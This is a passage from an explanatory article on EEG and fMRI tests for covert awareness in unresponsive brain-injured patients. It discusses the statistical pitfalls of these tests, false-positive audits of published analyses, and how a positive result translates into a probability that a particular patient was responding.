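3. A classifier learns from most of that patient's recordings which patterns follow "keep" and which follow "stop".
4. The classifier then labels recordings that it has not seen. The software repeats this with different recordings held back each time.
5. To find out how well chance alone would do, the software shuffles the "keep" and "stop" labels many times and runs the analysis again. The patient counts as positive if the real labels give a clearly better result than the shuffled ones.

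Suppose the classifier labels 65% of one patient's unseen recordings correctly. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffled versions do as well, chance would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

Each patient gets a separate classifier because injuries differ, and a pattern learned from healthy people might not appear in a damaged brain. The drawback is that the classifier can count any consistent difference in brain activity as a response, even a pattern that no healthy person has produced. Researchers then have to work out what caused the pattern. In the tennis scan, by contrast, the patient's activity had to match what healthy people show.

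The summary in NEJM Clinician reports that 16 of 104 patients (15%) tested positive, some possibly by chance. Hawkins describes positive patients as "over four times more likely" to be independent a year later. That figure fits the odds ratio, which is between four and five, but positive patients were only about three times as likely to be independent (44% versus 14%).

The difference in recovery is some evidence that the classifier was detecting more than noise, because noise would not predict who recovers, but it is much weaker evidence of awareness. Patients with less brain damage probably recover better and also produce more orderly EEG responses, and both could be true even if none of them was aware during the test.

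### The six-centre study

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of these tests. Six centres contributed data collected between 2006 and 2023 on 353 adults, half of whom had traumatic injuries. The median time since injury was about eight months. Each patient had at least one CRS-R examination and, within a week of it, an fMRI or EEG test of command-following. A third of the patients had both fMRI and EEG tests. The CRS-R examiners did not know the results of the brain tests.

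Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI, EEG or both. They were younger than the patients who did not respond (median age 30.5 versus 45.3 years) and more often had a traumatic injury (65% versus 38%).

More than half of the 60 patients who tested positive were in the minimally conscious state minus, so they had already shown a behavioural sign of awareness. For them, the test added evidence that they understood language. The published percentages imply that about 32 of 101 patients in the minimally conscious state minus tested positive, compared with 28 of 140 in coma or the vegetative state. The rate among patients with no behavioural sign of awareness was therefore closer to one in five than one in four.

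Some of the 60 might also have followed a command if an examiner had tried again. The study required only one CRS-R examination, and a single examination often gives too low a diagnosis. Hawkins mentions a similar case from a 2010 fMRI study. A patient diagnosed as vegetative passed the scan and then met the criteria for the minimally conscious state on more thorough bedside testing.

The proportion of patients who tested positive ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Bodien and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in tasks, analyses and patients, and warn that their results may not apply everywhere. Patients counted as positive if they passed either fMRI or EEG. Those who had both tests made up 35% of the sample but 60% of the 60 positives. A second test increases the chance of detecting an aware patient, but also the chance of a misattributed response.

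fMRI and EEG rarely agreed on who was responding, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04, where zero is the agreement expected by chance. Insensitive tests often disagree even when both are sound. Suppose 40 in 100 patients are responding, each test detects 40% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and the tests err independently. Their kappa would be only about 0.19, and with 122 patients who had both tests, a measured value near zero could occur by chance. Patients' responsiveness may also have changed between sessions. Even so, the study provides no good evidence that fMRI and EEG identify the same people.

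### The argument from response to awareness

Nicholas Schiff, who led the six-centre study, concluded from it that a substantial number of people who seem unresponsive can hear what is going on around them, according to Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious*. Such conclusions depend on three premises.

1. The recorded signal differs between commands.
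2. It differs because the patient understood the commands and complied.
3. Complying requires awareness.

Therefore, the patient was aware during the test.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The first is a statistical claim, and it is false if the apparent response is only noise. We assume for now that it is true.

**Did the patient comply?** The main alternative explanation for the signal is that the brain reacts to words automatically. Critics of the 2006 study objected that hearing "tennis" might activate areas involved in movement even if the woman wasn't trying to imagine anything. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted throughout each 30-second imagery period, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should fade within seconds. That persistence, together with the match between her scan and those of healthy volunteers, makes compliance the best explanation.

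The reply is less helpful for EEG classifiers that use data from the few seconds after a command. "Keep" and "stop" differ in sound and meaning, so a brain that merely processed the words could react differently to each. Automatic language processing is also well documented. For example, words that healthy people cannot report seeing still produce the N400, an EEG signal that depends on meaning. Rohaut and colleagues use a separate term, higher-order cortex motor dissociation, for unresponsive patients whose brains process language but show no sign of following commands.

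Bodien and colleagues argue that their tests minimise spurious responses because a patient has to keep up several mental functions for minutes to pass. A longer test does make a stray signal less likely to affect the result. But repetition alone does not rule out an automatic reaction to "open your hand", because that reaction could occur every time the patient hears the words.

Different commands would test this directly. "Do not open and close your hand" contains nearly the same words as the command to move. A patient who complies should show the pattern for rest, whereas a brain that reacts automatically to "open" and "hand" should show the pattern for movement. Researchers could also explain once that a high tone means "move" and a low tone means "rest", and then play only the tones, so that the patient would have to remember and apply the rule to pass.

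The premise that following commands requires awareness is a claim about human brains, not a logical truth, since an automated telephone menu follows spoken commands without any awareness. The evidence for this premise is that people who can describe their experience are normally aware when they follow a new instruction for several minutes.

Sleep is a possible exception. In a 2014 experiment led by Sid Kouider in Paris, volunteers sorted spoken words into categories by pressing a button with the left or right hand as they drifted off. Once they were asleep, their EEGs still showed them preparing to move the correct hand when they heard new words. They did not remember those words when they woke. A sleeping brain can therefore process a word's meaning and prepare the matching action without leaving a memory the person can report.

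This result weakens the third premise but does not refute it. The volunteers had learned and practised the rule while awake, whereas an unresponsive patient has to take in a new instruction. The volunteers may also have been briefly aware of the words and then forgotten them. Other sleepers are clearly aware. In 2021 researchers reported that some lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, had answered simple sums by moving their eyes.

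Support for the premise also depends on the theory of consciousness. Under global workspace theory, people are conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for memory, planning and speech. Following a new instruction for several minutes needs that kind of availability, so the theory strongly supports the premise. Higher-order theories also require the brain to represent its own mental state, so under these theories a patient could in principle follow a command without being aware of doing so.

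Other theories put less weight on what a person can do. According to recurrent processing theory, loops of activity within the sensory areas are enough for experience, so a patient might consciously hear a voice but be unable to act on it. Integrated information theory, which inspired the perturbational complexity index, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Under this theory, a system with the wrong structure could obey commands without experiencing anything. Its supporters therefore have reason to prefer measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse over scanning patients who are asked to imagine playing tennis.

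No experiment has settled the dispute between these theories, and abilities that occur together in a healthy brain might occur separately in an injured one. But doctors who take a hand squeeze on the CRS-R as evidence of awareness already rely on the third premise, so they have no good reason to reject it when interpreting a brain response. For the EEG tests, the second premise is weaker than the third, because an examiner can see a hand squeeze but has to infer compliance from a statistical pattern in the EEG.

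### Controlling a tone

In the 2026 Columbia study, published in *Brain*, the 41 patients could hear the effect of their own brain activity as they produced it, so the study did more than classify recordings afterwards. *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting* (Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, tried with 18 intensive-care patients and five healthy volunteers.

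In the new study, each patient trained briefly before trying to control the beeps. A recorded voice encouraged patients when the beeps changed and congratulated them when they reached the target, according to Healthcare in Europe. *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026) reports that thirteen patients succeeded. That is 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 47%. Lenz adds that patients who could control the tone later regained consciousness and independence much more often, but that the study was small and took place at a single hospital.

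Control of this kind could be stronger evidence than a single classification. If the researchers stop changing the decoder (the program that turns brain activity into sound) after the training period, every later trial is a new test of a prediction. A patient who speeds up the beeps on request and leaves them alone when asked to rest has also shown control in both directions. If the computer chooses "faster" or "rest" at random on each of 20 trials, random guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time.

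The account in Healthcare in Europe does not mention the controls needed to judge how much the tone adds. The beeps will sometimes speed up because the EEG varies by itself, so researchers need to know how often the beeps reach the target when nobody has given a command. Recordings from healthy volunteers would show how often people succeed when they are certainly trying. If the decoder keeps adjusting to the patient during the test, it could also start relying on patterns unrelated to the command. Researchers could check for accidental success by playing patients a tone controlled by someone else's recording.

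Feedback also raises a new objection to the second premise. Animals and people can learn to change their brain activity when a reward follows the right pattern, and some people do so without knowing what they are controlling. A patient might likewise learn to speed up the beeps without understanding the instruction, though it is hard to see how this would happen in a short session. If patients could switch direction as soon as the instruction changed, learning by reward would be an unlikely explanation.

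Every patient with cognitive motor dissociation on the separate examination also controlled the tone. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be. If the separate examination was the usual EEG one, both tests relied on scalp electrodes and attempted hand movements. An automatic reaction to hearing "open" and "close", or a faint muscle twitch that the electrodes picked up, could then produce a positive result on both.

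Repeating the test on different days also protects against a chance positive, but only if researchers count the failures too. The University of Bath reports that its researchers used a wearable EEG headset to find previously undetected signs of consciousness across several sessions. In the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, studies with more EEG sessions per patient reported more positives. Fluctuations in the patients' condition could explain this, but so could the extra chances to pass by accident.

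### Why no response does not show that a patient is unaware

A patient who does not comply with the test may still be aware, even if complying requires awareness. Awareness alone may not be enough to pass, just as being able to walk is not enough to win a marathon.

Rohaut and colleagues point out that an aware patient must also understand the command, want to take part, and remember the instruction long enough for the classifier to detect a difference. Deafness and aphasia can prevent this, as they can at the bedside, and so can pain or abulia, a loss of the will to act that some brain injuries cause. So can delirium, whose prevalence in intensive care they put at 30%. In up to half of these cases the patient is quiet and withdrawn, which makes the delirium easy to miss. Seizures, coughing and electrical noise from other equipment can also spoil an EEG.

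Suppose an aware patient has an 85% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions: hearing the command, understanding it, staying attentive, being willing, and producing a signal strong enough to record. The chance of meeting all five is 0.85^5, or about 44%, so more than half of aware patients would fail at least one.

The real figures are similar. In the six-centre study, the brain tests missed more than 60% of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside. Even healthy people sometimes fail the tests. Bodien and colleagues report that 70% to 100% of healthy volunteers responded in the centres' earlier trials, which had 5 to 16 healthy volunteers each.

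Hawkins cites an fMRI study of imagined movement in which three people did not show command-following. One of them later emerged from the minimally conscious state and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Sedation can also conceal experience. Rohaut and colleagues cite research in which people who did not respond under propofol, a common anaesthetic, had conscious experiences.

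### What a positive result leaves unknown

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the minutes of the test. A patient who follows a command at ten may be unaware by noon. The result also does not show how much the patient understands beyond the command. Schiff's claim that such patients can hear what goes on around them is reasonable, since they must have heard the instructions. But following a conversation between relatives or understanding a diagnosis takes much more than responding to "open your hand".

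Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is having information that one can use for reasoning and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Rohaut and colleagues adopt a definition that corresponds to access consciousness. A command test suits this definition because the patient has to use what the voice said. The test offers only indirect evidence about how anything feels to the patient. It involves no painful or emotional stimulus, so a positive result cannot show whether the patient is in pain, frightened, bored or at peace.

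A negative result does not prove that a patient is free of suffering. In 1994 an American task force declared that patients in a persistent vegetative state were unaware and could not feel pain. Hawkins contrasts this with the view, held by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and others, that structures below the cortex contribute to pain, hunger and emotion. If this view is right, a patient could suffer without being able to follow any instruction. Hawkins therefore recommends that doctors strongly consider pain relief whatever the test shows.

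Patients who can think may also suffer in ways that pain relief does not treat. Hawkins argues that healthy people cope with distressing thoughts partly by distracting themselves, and that these patients cannot. She cites estimates that 15% to 30% of patients with cognitive motor dissociation never regain consciousness, which in practice means that they never show it in their behaviour. If their test results were correct, some of them may have been aware for a long time but unable to tell anyone. Nobody knows how common this is or what it is like.

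The most direct way to find out what a patient feels would be to ask. One unresponsive patient has answered simple yes-or-no questions in an fMRI scanner, and Claassen wants to develop the tone system so that patients can report pain or hunger. Families who took part in the Columbia study also asked for this, and for a loved one's voice to replace the recorded one. Patients cannot yet use the system to hold a conversation. Hawkins writes that even a reliable yes-or-no channel would leave most patients unable to make complex decisions about their treatment, because they tire quickly and their attention fluctuates. But if a patient could answer "Are you in pain?" and repeat the answer, staff would learn something they cannot learn from the existing command tests.

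## False positives: responses found where no command was given

Inferring awareness from a brain response depends first on statistical evidence that the patient's brain activity differs between commands. Researchers disputed whether there was such evidence in a 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Damian Cruse, Adrian Owen and their colleagues, which reported that EEG showed 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state following commands. When other researchers reanalysed the same recordings with different statistics, no patient tested positive.

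### Three patients, then none

Cruse's team asked patients to imagine either closing the right hand into a fist or wiggling their toes. Each block began with one of these instructions, followed by 15 tones, 3 to 6.5 seconds apart, and the patient had to imagine the movement at every tone. The researchers trained a classifier to tell hand trials from toe trials, using 30,000 measurements per trial. They trained it on all the blocks except one hand block and the neighbouring toe block, then tested it on those two. In the three patients they counted as responding, it classified 61%, 71% and 78% of trials correctly.

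The team used the binomial distribution to test whether chance could explain these scores. This works only if the trials are independent, like coin flips. Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013), argued that they were not, because trials in the same block share whatever else is going on at the time. If a patient's face muscles are tense during one hand block, all 15 of its trials will look alike for a reason unrelated to the hand.

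*Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* compares the error in the binomial test to miscounting coins. Flipping 100 pennies gives 70 or more heads about once in 25,000 attempts. Flipping 10 dimes and counting each as ten pennies gives "70 or more heads" about once in six. The binomial test treats the second result as if it were as unlikely as the first.

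Goldfine's team found signs in the recordings that the trials were not independent. When they tested the classifier on hand and toe blocks from different parts of the session instead of neighbouring blocks, its accuracy fell to chance in one of the three patients and below chance in another. The third patient had too few blocks for a clear answer. Across all 16 patients, the classifier also scored far below chance more often than expected. Dependent trials make extreme scores more common in both directions, whereas a real response would not make a classifier consistently wrong.

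They then repeated the analysis without assuming independence. They tested every pairing of a hand block with a toe block, and assessed statistical significance by shuffling the labels of whole blocks instead of using the binomial distribution.

| Patient | Accuracy, neighbouring blocks | p-value, binomial test | Accuracy, all pairs of blocks | p-value, whole blocks shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
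| 1 | 61% | 0.0015 | 56% | 0.093 |
| 12 | 71% | 0.0000003 | 59% | 0.065 |
| 13 | 78% | 0.00000003 | 80% | 0.029 |

Only patient 13's p-value was still below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the study had tested 16 patients. If none of the 16 was responding and each had a 5% chance of passing by accident, there was a 56% chance that at least one would pass. Goldfine's team therefore applied a false-discovery correction, which tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false positives among all positives. After the correction, no patient passed, but two of the three healthy volunteers in their sample whom the original method had counted as responding still did.

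Patient 13 also failed a control. The classifier could tell this patient's hand trials from toe trials in the half second before the tone (p = 0.01), when there should have been little to detect. Cruse's team had reported that no positive patient had a p-value below 0.05 in that period, and later said they had meant to write 0.01. The failed control is not decisive, because it also happened with a healthy volunteer, who may still have been imagining the previous movement. But none of the 16 patients showed the change in EEG rhythms that normally accompanies imagined movement, though all five healthy volunteers did.

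### The reply, and what corrections cost

The philosopher Birch (2023) writes in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty* that Cruse's team accepted none of these criticisms. The team feared that "conservative corrections" would make the test miss patients who really were responding.

The critics have the stronger argument about the independence of trials, because they found the dependence in the recordings themselves. The reply is more convincing about the correction for testing 16 patients, because shuffling whole blocks allows only a limited number of arrangements. Patient 13 had four pairs of blocks, which can be arranged in 35 ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/35, or 0.029, which is the value this patient got.

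The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.003. Eleven of the 16 patients had too few blocks to reach 0.003 however well they responded. The milder correction that Goldfine's team preferred would almost certainly have missed a response from any of those eleven if no other patient had responded. The reanalysis therefore removes the evidence that the three patients followed commands, but it does not show that they failed to, and Goldfine and colleagues do not claim it does.

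Mixing the order of instructions avoids much of the problem. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) tested a man who had been in a vegetative state for 12 years. On each trial, they told him to try to move his left hand, try to move his right hand, or relax, and they never gave the same instruction more than three times in a row. A slow change in muscle tension would then affect all three kinds of trial about equally. Because they had searched many moments in the recording for the best result, they also shuffled the trial labels 1,000 times and kept the best score from each shuffle to allow for that search.

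The man tested positive for the left hand, with a top accuracy of 67%, but not for the right. Six healthy volunteers also did the task and, in a separate run, heard the same commands while letting their minds wander. All six tested positive when they followed the commands, and none did when they ignored them. The control is sensible because the volunteers heard the words both times, but six people are too few. With a false positive rate of one in ten, all six would still test negative about half the time. Healthy volunteers also produce fewer muscle artefacts than patients.

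Trying several analyses on the same patients creates more chances for accidental positives. Höller, Bergmann and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery*, tried 20 EEG measures on 14 patients. Five patients passed on at least one measure, but none did after a false-discovery correction. One of the five had the same value on every trial, so the classifier could not tell the trials apart and the positive result was an error. No patient passed on either of the two measures that worked best in healthy people.

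Höller and colleagues assumed that their patients could not do the task, because the CRS-R had classed them as vegetative or minimally conscious. On that assumption, any positive result in a patient counts as false, even if it correctly detects a hidden response. Their study shows how easily accidental positives arise, but not whether any particular patient was responding.

### Five of Claassen's sixteen positives

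Claassen's 2019 study of 104 unresponsive patients in intensive care came after this dispute. In a Columbia University Irving Medical Center account of the study, Claassen warns that researchers can mistake artefacts for brain activation if they design the test badly or apply the analysis incorrectly. The team corrected for repeated recordings of the same patient, but not for the number of patients.

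Birch quotes the study's supplement as saying that five of the 16 positive results were probably due to "statistical fluctuations". The number seems to be 5% of the 104 patients, which is 5.2. But that is the expected number of false positives only if none of the 104 was responding. A positive result in a patient who is responding is not false, so the 5% rate applies only to patients who were not responding, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

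The table shows how the expected number changes with the number of patients who were truly responding. The last column gives the sensitivity the test would need to produce 16 positives in total.

| Truly responding, out of 104 | Expected chance positives | True positives needed to make 16 | Sensitivity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Impossible |
| 12 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 95% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 59% |
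| 50 | 2.7 | 13.3 | 27% |

The six-centre study found a sensitivity of roughly 40% among patients who could follow commands at the bedside. If the test was about as sensitive in the 104 patients, about 31 of them were responding and three or four of the positives were due to chance.

The 5% is also only the test's intended false positive rate. When Gorenshtein and colleagues ran Claassen's public code on recordings without commands, it gave a positive result for 6.9% of one group of patients and 3.4% of another. Among 104 patients who were not responding, the first rate would produce about seven false positives and the second three or four. Five is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, even though the supplement's argument for it is incomplete.

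### Running the analyses on recordings without commands

Recordings in which nobody gave a command can be used to measure a false-call rate, the share of patients an analysis classifies as positive when there was nothing to respond to. Gorenshtein and colleagues call this a "ghost response check" and credit the idea to *Covert Consciousness: Epistemic Limits of Its Definition and Detection* by Young, Nagel and colleagues (2025), who also wanted minimum standards for reporting such tests. Gorenshtein and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to run the check across published analyses or in patients.

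They rebuilt 11 analyses published between 2011 and 2026. Ten were for detecting command-following, and one, which they report separately, was for detecting other hidden processing. They applied each analysis's command schedule to an ordinary EEG, as if commands had been spoken at those times, and ran the analysis as usual. Where a publication left a step unspecified, they tried every option that fitted the text and reported the one with the fewest positives, which favours the original methods.

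The researchers began with 974 patients who had EEGs for ordinary clinical reasons, such as epilepsy monitoring, then fixed all the rules and repeated the work on 730 new patients from the same archive. Two smaller sets came from 38 patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness and 544 patients in a coma 24 hours after cardiac arrest. Some recordings were unsuitable for some analyses, so the number of patients each percentage is based on varies.

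Three of the ten command-following analyses had clearly excessive rates:

- a test that Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011, which compares the strength of EEG rhythms after a command and at rest;
- a rule that du Bois and colleagues published in 2026 for choosing patients to train on a brain-computer interface;
- a test that Guger and colleagues published in 2018, in which patients attend to vibrations on the skin.

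| Analysis | Rate its rule implies | First group | New patients | After cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 5% | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | About 6% | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018 | About 12% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| Other seven | 0.5% to 5% | 0% to 6.9% | 0% to 5.2% | 0% to 2.7% (three of the seven) |

The rates barely changed in the new patients, so the excess was not peculiar to the first group. The cardiac arrest results are the most worrying, because these patients were deeply comatose and doctors may be deciding about life support within days. The du Bois rule gave a positive result for 29 of 83 patients whose EEG was suppressed (showed almost no activity). In the small group with prolonged disorders of consciousness, it gave a positive result for 9 of 38 patients, compared with one for Claassen's analysis.

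Cruse's 2011 method was among the seven with low false-positive rates. It gave a positive result for about 2% of the new patients, four times the 0.5% expected under its rule.

### Why three analyses gave too many positives

The Goldfine test must estimate how much the difference between command and rest would vary by chance. It calculates several estimates from the stretch of EEG after each command. The published formula treats these estimates as independent evidence, even though those from the same stretch tend to rise and fall together. Goldfine's team later found the same kind of mistake in Cruse's study.

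On clinical EEG, a variance that accounted for this dependence between estimates was typically 3.9 times the value given by the formula. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a difference that appeared to be two standard errors from zero was only about one. The test gave no positives on 500 recordings of white noise, a random signal of steady strength, because white noise lacks the fluctuations in strength that make the estimates dependent on each other.

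Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the formula by treating each whole command as one piece of evidence. In the 342 recordings used to develop this correction, false positives fell from 79 to 2. They then tested the code, without changing it further, on patients they had not used to develop it. It gave a positive result for 6 of 722 new patients (0.8%) and 12 of 494 patients after cardiac arrest (2.4%).

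The correction reduced detection only slightly, at least for an easy comparison. In 61 sessions in which stroke patients alternated between resting and imagining a hand movement, the corrected test detected a difference in 93.4%, compared with 98.4% for the original. When 47 other stroke patients alternated between imagining left-hand and right-hand movements, the corrected test detected a difference in only 4.3% of them. The test can therefore show that a patient is doing something other than resting, but this is weaker evidence that the patient is following the command than a pattern specific to the named hand would be.

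The du Bois rule has a different problem. It compares a classifier's best accuracy during a long task period with its best accuracy during a short period beforehand. The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even when all of them are random, just as the highest of ten dice averages 5.8 and the highest of two averages 4.5. The method also tries many classifier settings and keeps the best, which is another way for a high score to arise by chance. The rule gave a positive result for 38% of the white-noise recordings.

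The original publication also describes a test in which the labels are shuffled, but does not require passing it to enter training. When Gorenshtein and colleagues added that requirement, the false-call rate fell from 22.2% to 2.3% in the first group and from 27.3% to 1.0% after cardiac arrest. The rule only determines who starts training, so the higher figures are not the rate at which du Bois and colleagues would declare a patient aware.

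The Guger test has a low passing mark. The program makes ten guesses about which of eight stimuli the patient was attending to, and the patient passes if more than 23% are right, so three correct guesses are enough. If the program guessed at random, with a one in eight chance of being right each time, it would get at least three right about 12% of the time, which is close to the measured false positive rates.

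All three analyses can detect real responses. The Guger test gave a positive result in 36 of 38 sessions in which volunteers counted touches on one finger. Such tests are usually validated this way, but this leaves their false-positive rate unknown. Gorenshtein and colleagues assembled 51 sessions from recordings of 51 healthy volunteers imagining movements. The Goldfine test detected a response in all 51 sessions, but it also gave a positive result in 14 of them after the researchers shuffled the labels.

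### Two programs from the same publication

Gorenshtein and colleagues also checked two of their analyses against second versions, which someone without access to the first versions wrote from the publications alone. The two versions of the du Bois rule classified 96.0% and 26.5% of the same recordings as positive, with a kappa of 0.02, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. The two versions of the Guger test classified 17.4% and 8.4% as positive, with a kappa of 0.26. The team had set 0.6 as the minimum acceptable kappa.

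For the du Bois rule, most of the gap came from whether the researchers hold back random trials or whole blocks to test the classifier, a choice that the publication does not mention. If they hold back random trials, the classifier learns from other trials in the same block as the one it has to label, and it can use anything those trials have in common. Holding back whole blocks reduced the second version's rate from 96.0% to 42.5%. Fixing the classifier's settings in advance, instead of searching for the best ones, gave 14.0%.

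The shuffling test also produces too many false positives if the program searches for the best settings with the real labels but not with each set of shuffled labels, because only the real labels benefit from the search. With whole blocks held back, 56% of the recordings without commands passed the test when it was run this way, compared with 6% when the search was repeated for every shuffle.

These disagreements are also a reason for caution about the headline figures, since between one and four of the ten analyses significantly exceeded 5%, depending on the version. The disagreements also mean that a hospital could follow a published method faithfully and end up with a test whose false-positive rate is several times the original's.

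### Seven chances to pass

Patients' responsiveness fluctuates, so specialists recommend repeating the test. But if one positive result is enough to count a patient as responsive, each repetition adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a test has a 14% false-positive rate per run and is repeated for a total of seven independent runs. A patient who is not responding would then have a 1 − 0.86^7, or about 65%, chance of at least one positive result.

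Gorenshtein and colleagues found that, in 639 patients with seven runs of the Guger test, the share with at least one positive rose from 14.1% after one run to 62.9% after seven. The rate was 24.5% under the original publication's rule, which accepts a positive on either of two runs. Published studies using the test have allowed between one and seven runs.

One simple way to limit false positives is to require more positive runs. At a false positive rate of 14% per run, a patient who is not responding has only about a 6% chance of passing three or more of seven runs. Another is to make each run harder to pass. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 5% over seven independent runs requires a rate of about 0.7% per run. Both methods require an accurate count of the runs, including the failed ones.

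Claassen's study used a third approach, applying the same false-discovery correction across each patient's recordings that Goldfine's team had applied across patients. Birch objects that this gives an individual patient too little protection, because a false positive would be very likely after 100 recordings. A false positive is that likely only for patients who respond in some of the recordings, and the overall conclusion that they can respond would still be right. If a patient never responds, every positive is false, and the correction keeps the chance of even one at about 5%, provided that the test's p-values are accurate.

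### What the false-call rates do not measure

The clinical false-positive rate could be higher or lower than the figures from Gorenshtein and colleagues. It could be higher because patients in a real test hear the commands and may react automatically to the words, which can't be detected in a recording made without commands. It could be lower because, for example, some of the original teams had experts remove artefacts by eye, a step that Gorenshtein and colleagues replaced with automatic rules.

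The audit does not show that any patient in the original studies was wrongly classified. Those patients had different injuries and recordings, and the rebuilt programs are not exact copies. For the commercial system behind the Guger test, Gorenshtein and colleagues worked from published descriptions, without the company's software. Most of their recordings came from people without a disorder of consciousness, and the repeated runs were sections of one recording, not tests on different days. They also settled some of their rules after seeing the first results, although the 730 new patients are a good safeguard against that.

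Despite these limits, the audit shows that knowing the method and classifier is not enough to judge a positive result, because the false-call rate depends on the whole procedure, including how many runs are counted. Gorenshtein and colleagues recommend reporting every positive result with the false-call rate of the exact rule used and the share of known responders that rule detects.

### Responses that the tests miss

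That second figure matters because a test that rarely detects anything will also produce few false positives. Another analysis from Guger's group, published in 2017, was among the seven with low false-call rates. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran it on recordings of 47 awake patients with a recent stroke who had been told to imagine moving a hand. It detected a response in 9 of them (19%, 95% confidence interval 9% to 33%). Nobody could confirm that all 47 did the task, so some of the other 38 may not have tried, but it is unlikely that four in five did nothing. An unresponsive patient with a severe brain injury would probably find the task harder.

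The task can cause a test to miss aware patients. Cruse's 2011 test required patients to remember an instruction for up to 90 seconds, and his team later acknowledged that this had probably excluded some aware patients. Three of the 12 healthy volunteers in that study did not pass either. Cruse and colleagues therefore call it a "null" result, not a negative one, when they find no response, because it leaves open whether the patient is aware.

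Measures against false positives can also make a test less sensitive, though the size of this effect varies widely between methods. Randomising the order of trials lowered false-positive rates on clinical EEG to between 3.6% and 6.0%. When Gorenshtein and colleagues added artificial responses to the recordings, randomisation also lowered the Goldfine test's detection rate by 17 to 57 percentage points, depending on the conditions. It had little effect on the detection rates of some other analyses.

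The same was true with thresholds strict enough to allow for five runs. The Goldfine test still detected 95% of the stroke patients' sessions in a single run. The du Bois method detected 16% of sessions in the same dataset, although it had to distinguish two kinds of imagined movement, which is harder. The Guger test detected 30% of runs in volunteers counting touches, all of whom were awake and able to follow the instructions.

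## The probability that a particular patient is responding

False-call and detection rates describe how a test performs across many patients, but a family wants to know about one patient. Suppose a hospital tells a woman that her husband's EEG test was "positive". She will probably conclude that he responded, although the word means only that his score passed a threshold. The probability that he responded also depends on how far his score exceeded the threshold, how often the test is wrong, and how likely a response was before the test.

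### Why a study's error rate does not settle one case

A p-value of 0.05 means that a patient who is not responding would have a 5% chance of scoring at least this well. It is easily misread as a 5% chance that the patient is not responding.

The false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, is closer to what the family wants to know. Claassen's team attributed five of its 16 positives to chance, a rate of 31%, which leaves an average probability of 69% that a patient with a positive result responded. This average should not be given to each family as their relative's probability because, as Birch points out, the evidence was stronger for some patients than for others. One patient may have barely passed the threshold, while another may have had a score that chance would produce once in 10,000 attempts. The average is too high for the first patient and too low for the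 second. It also applies only to hospitals with the same base rate as the study.

Brian Edlow and Joseph Fins have suggested giving families the test's sensitivity and specificity. Birch expects error rates to confuse, alarm and mislead families, but cites no study showing this. The stronger objection is that sensitivity and specificity don't account for how likely a response was to begin with, so a family could understand both figures and still not know how likely it is that the patient responded.

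### From a p-value to an upper limit

Birch's 2023 proposal replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. The calculation starts from the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the result is if the patient is responding than if the patient is not. Calculating it exactly requires knowing how responding patients tend to score, which researchers rarely know. The p-value alone, however, gives an upper limit, called the Bayes factor bound:

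Bayes factor bound = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) justify this formula in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*. One derivation starts with patients who are not responding. A sound test gives them every p-value between 0 and 1 equally often, so a graph of how often each value occurs is flat, with a height of 1. In responding patients, small p-values should be more common. This derivation assumes that their graph follows the curve k × p^(k−1), where k is between 0 and 1 and a smaller k puts more p-values close to zero. The height of this curve at the observed p-value is then the Bayes factor. Nobody knows k, so the formula uses k = −1/ln p, the value that makes the curve highest at that point.

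A clinician then enters the prior probability that the patient is responding. The software converts it to odds by dividing it by the probability that the patient is not responding, so a prior of 10% becomes 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. It multiplies these odds by the bound to get the highest odds the result can support, then converts those to a probability using the formula odds/(1 + odds).

For p = 0.01, the upper bound on the Bayes factor is 8.0. With a 10% prior probability that the patient is responding, the posterior odds are at most 8.0 × 1/9, or 0.89, so the posterior probability is at most 0.89/1.89, or 47%.

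| p-value | Bayes factor bound | Upper limit, prior 0.1% | Upper limit, prior 10% | Upper limit, prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.2% | 21% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.8% | 47% | 77% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 5% | 86% | 96% |

With a 10% prior, a patient who has just passed the usual threshold is still probably not responding. The upper limit on the probability of responding is 22% for the patient with p = 0.049 and 98% for the patient with p = 0.0001, whereas the false discovery rate did not distinguish between them.

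### Choosing the prior

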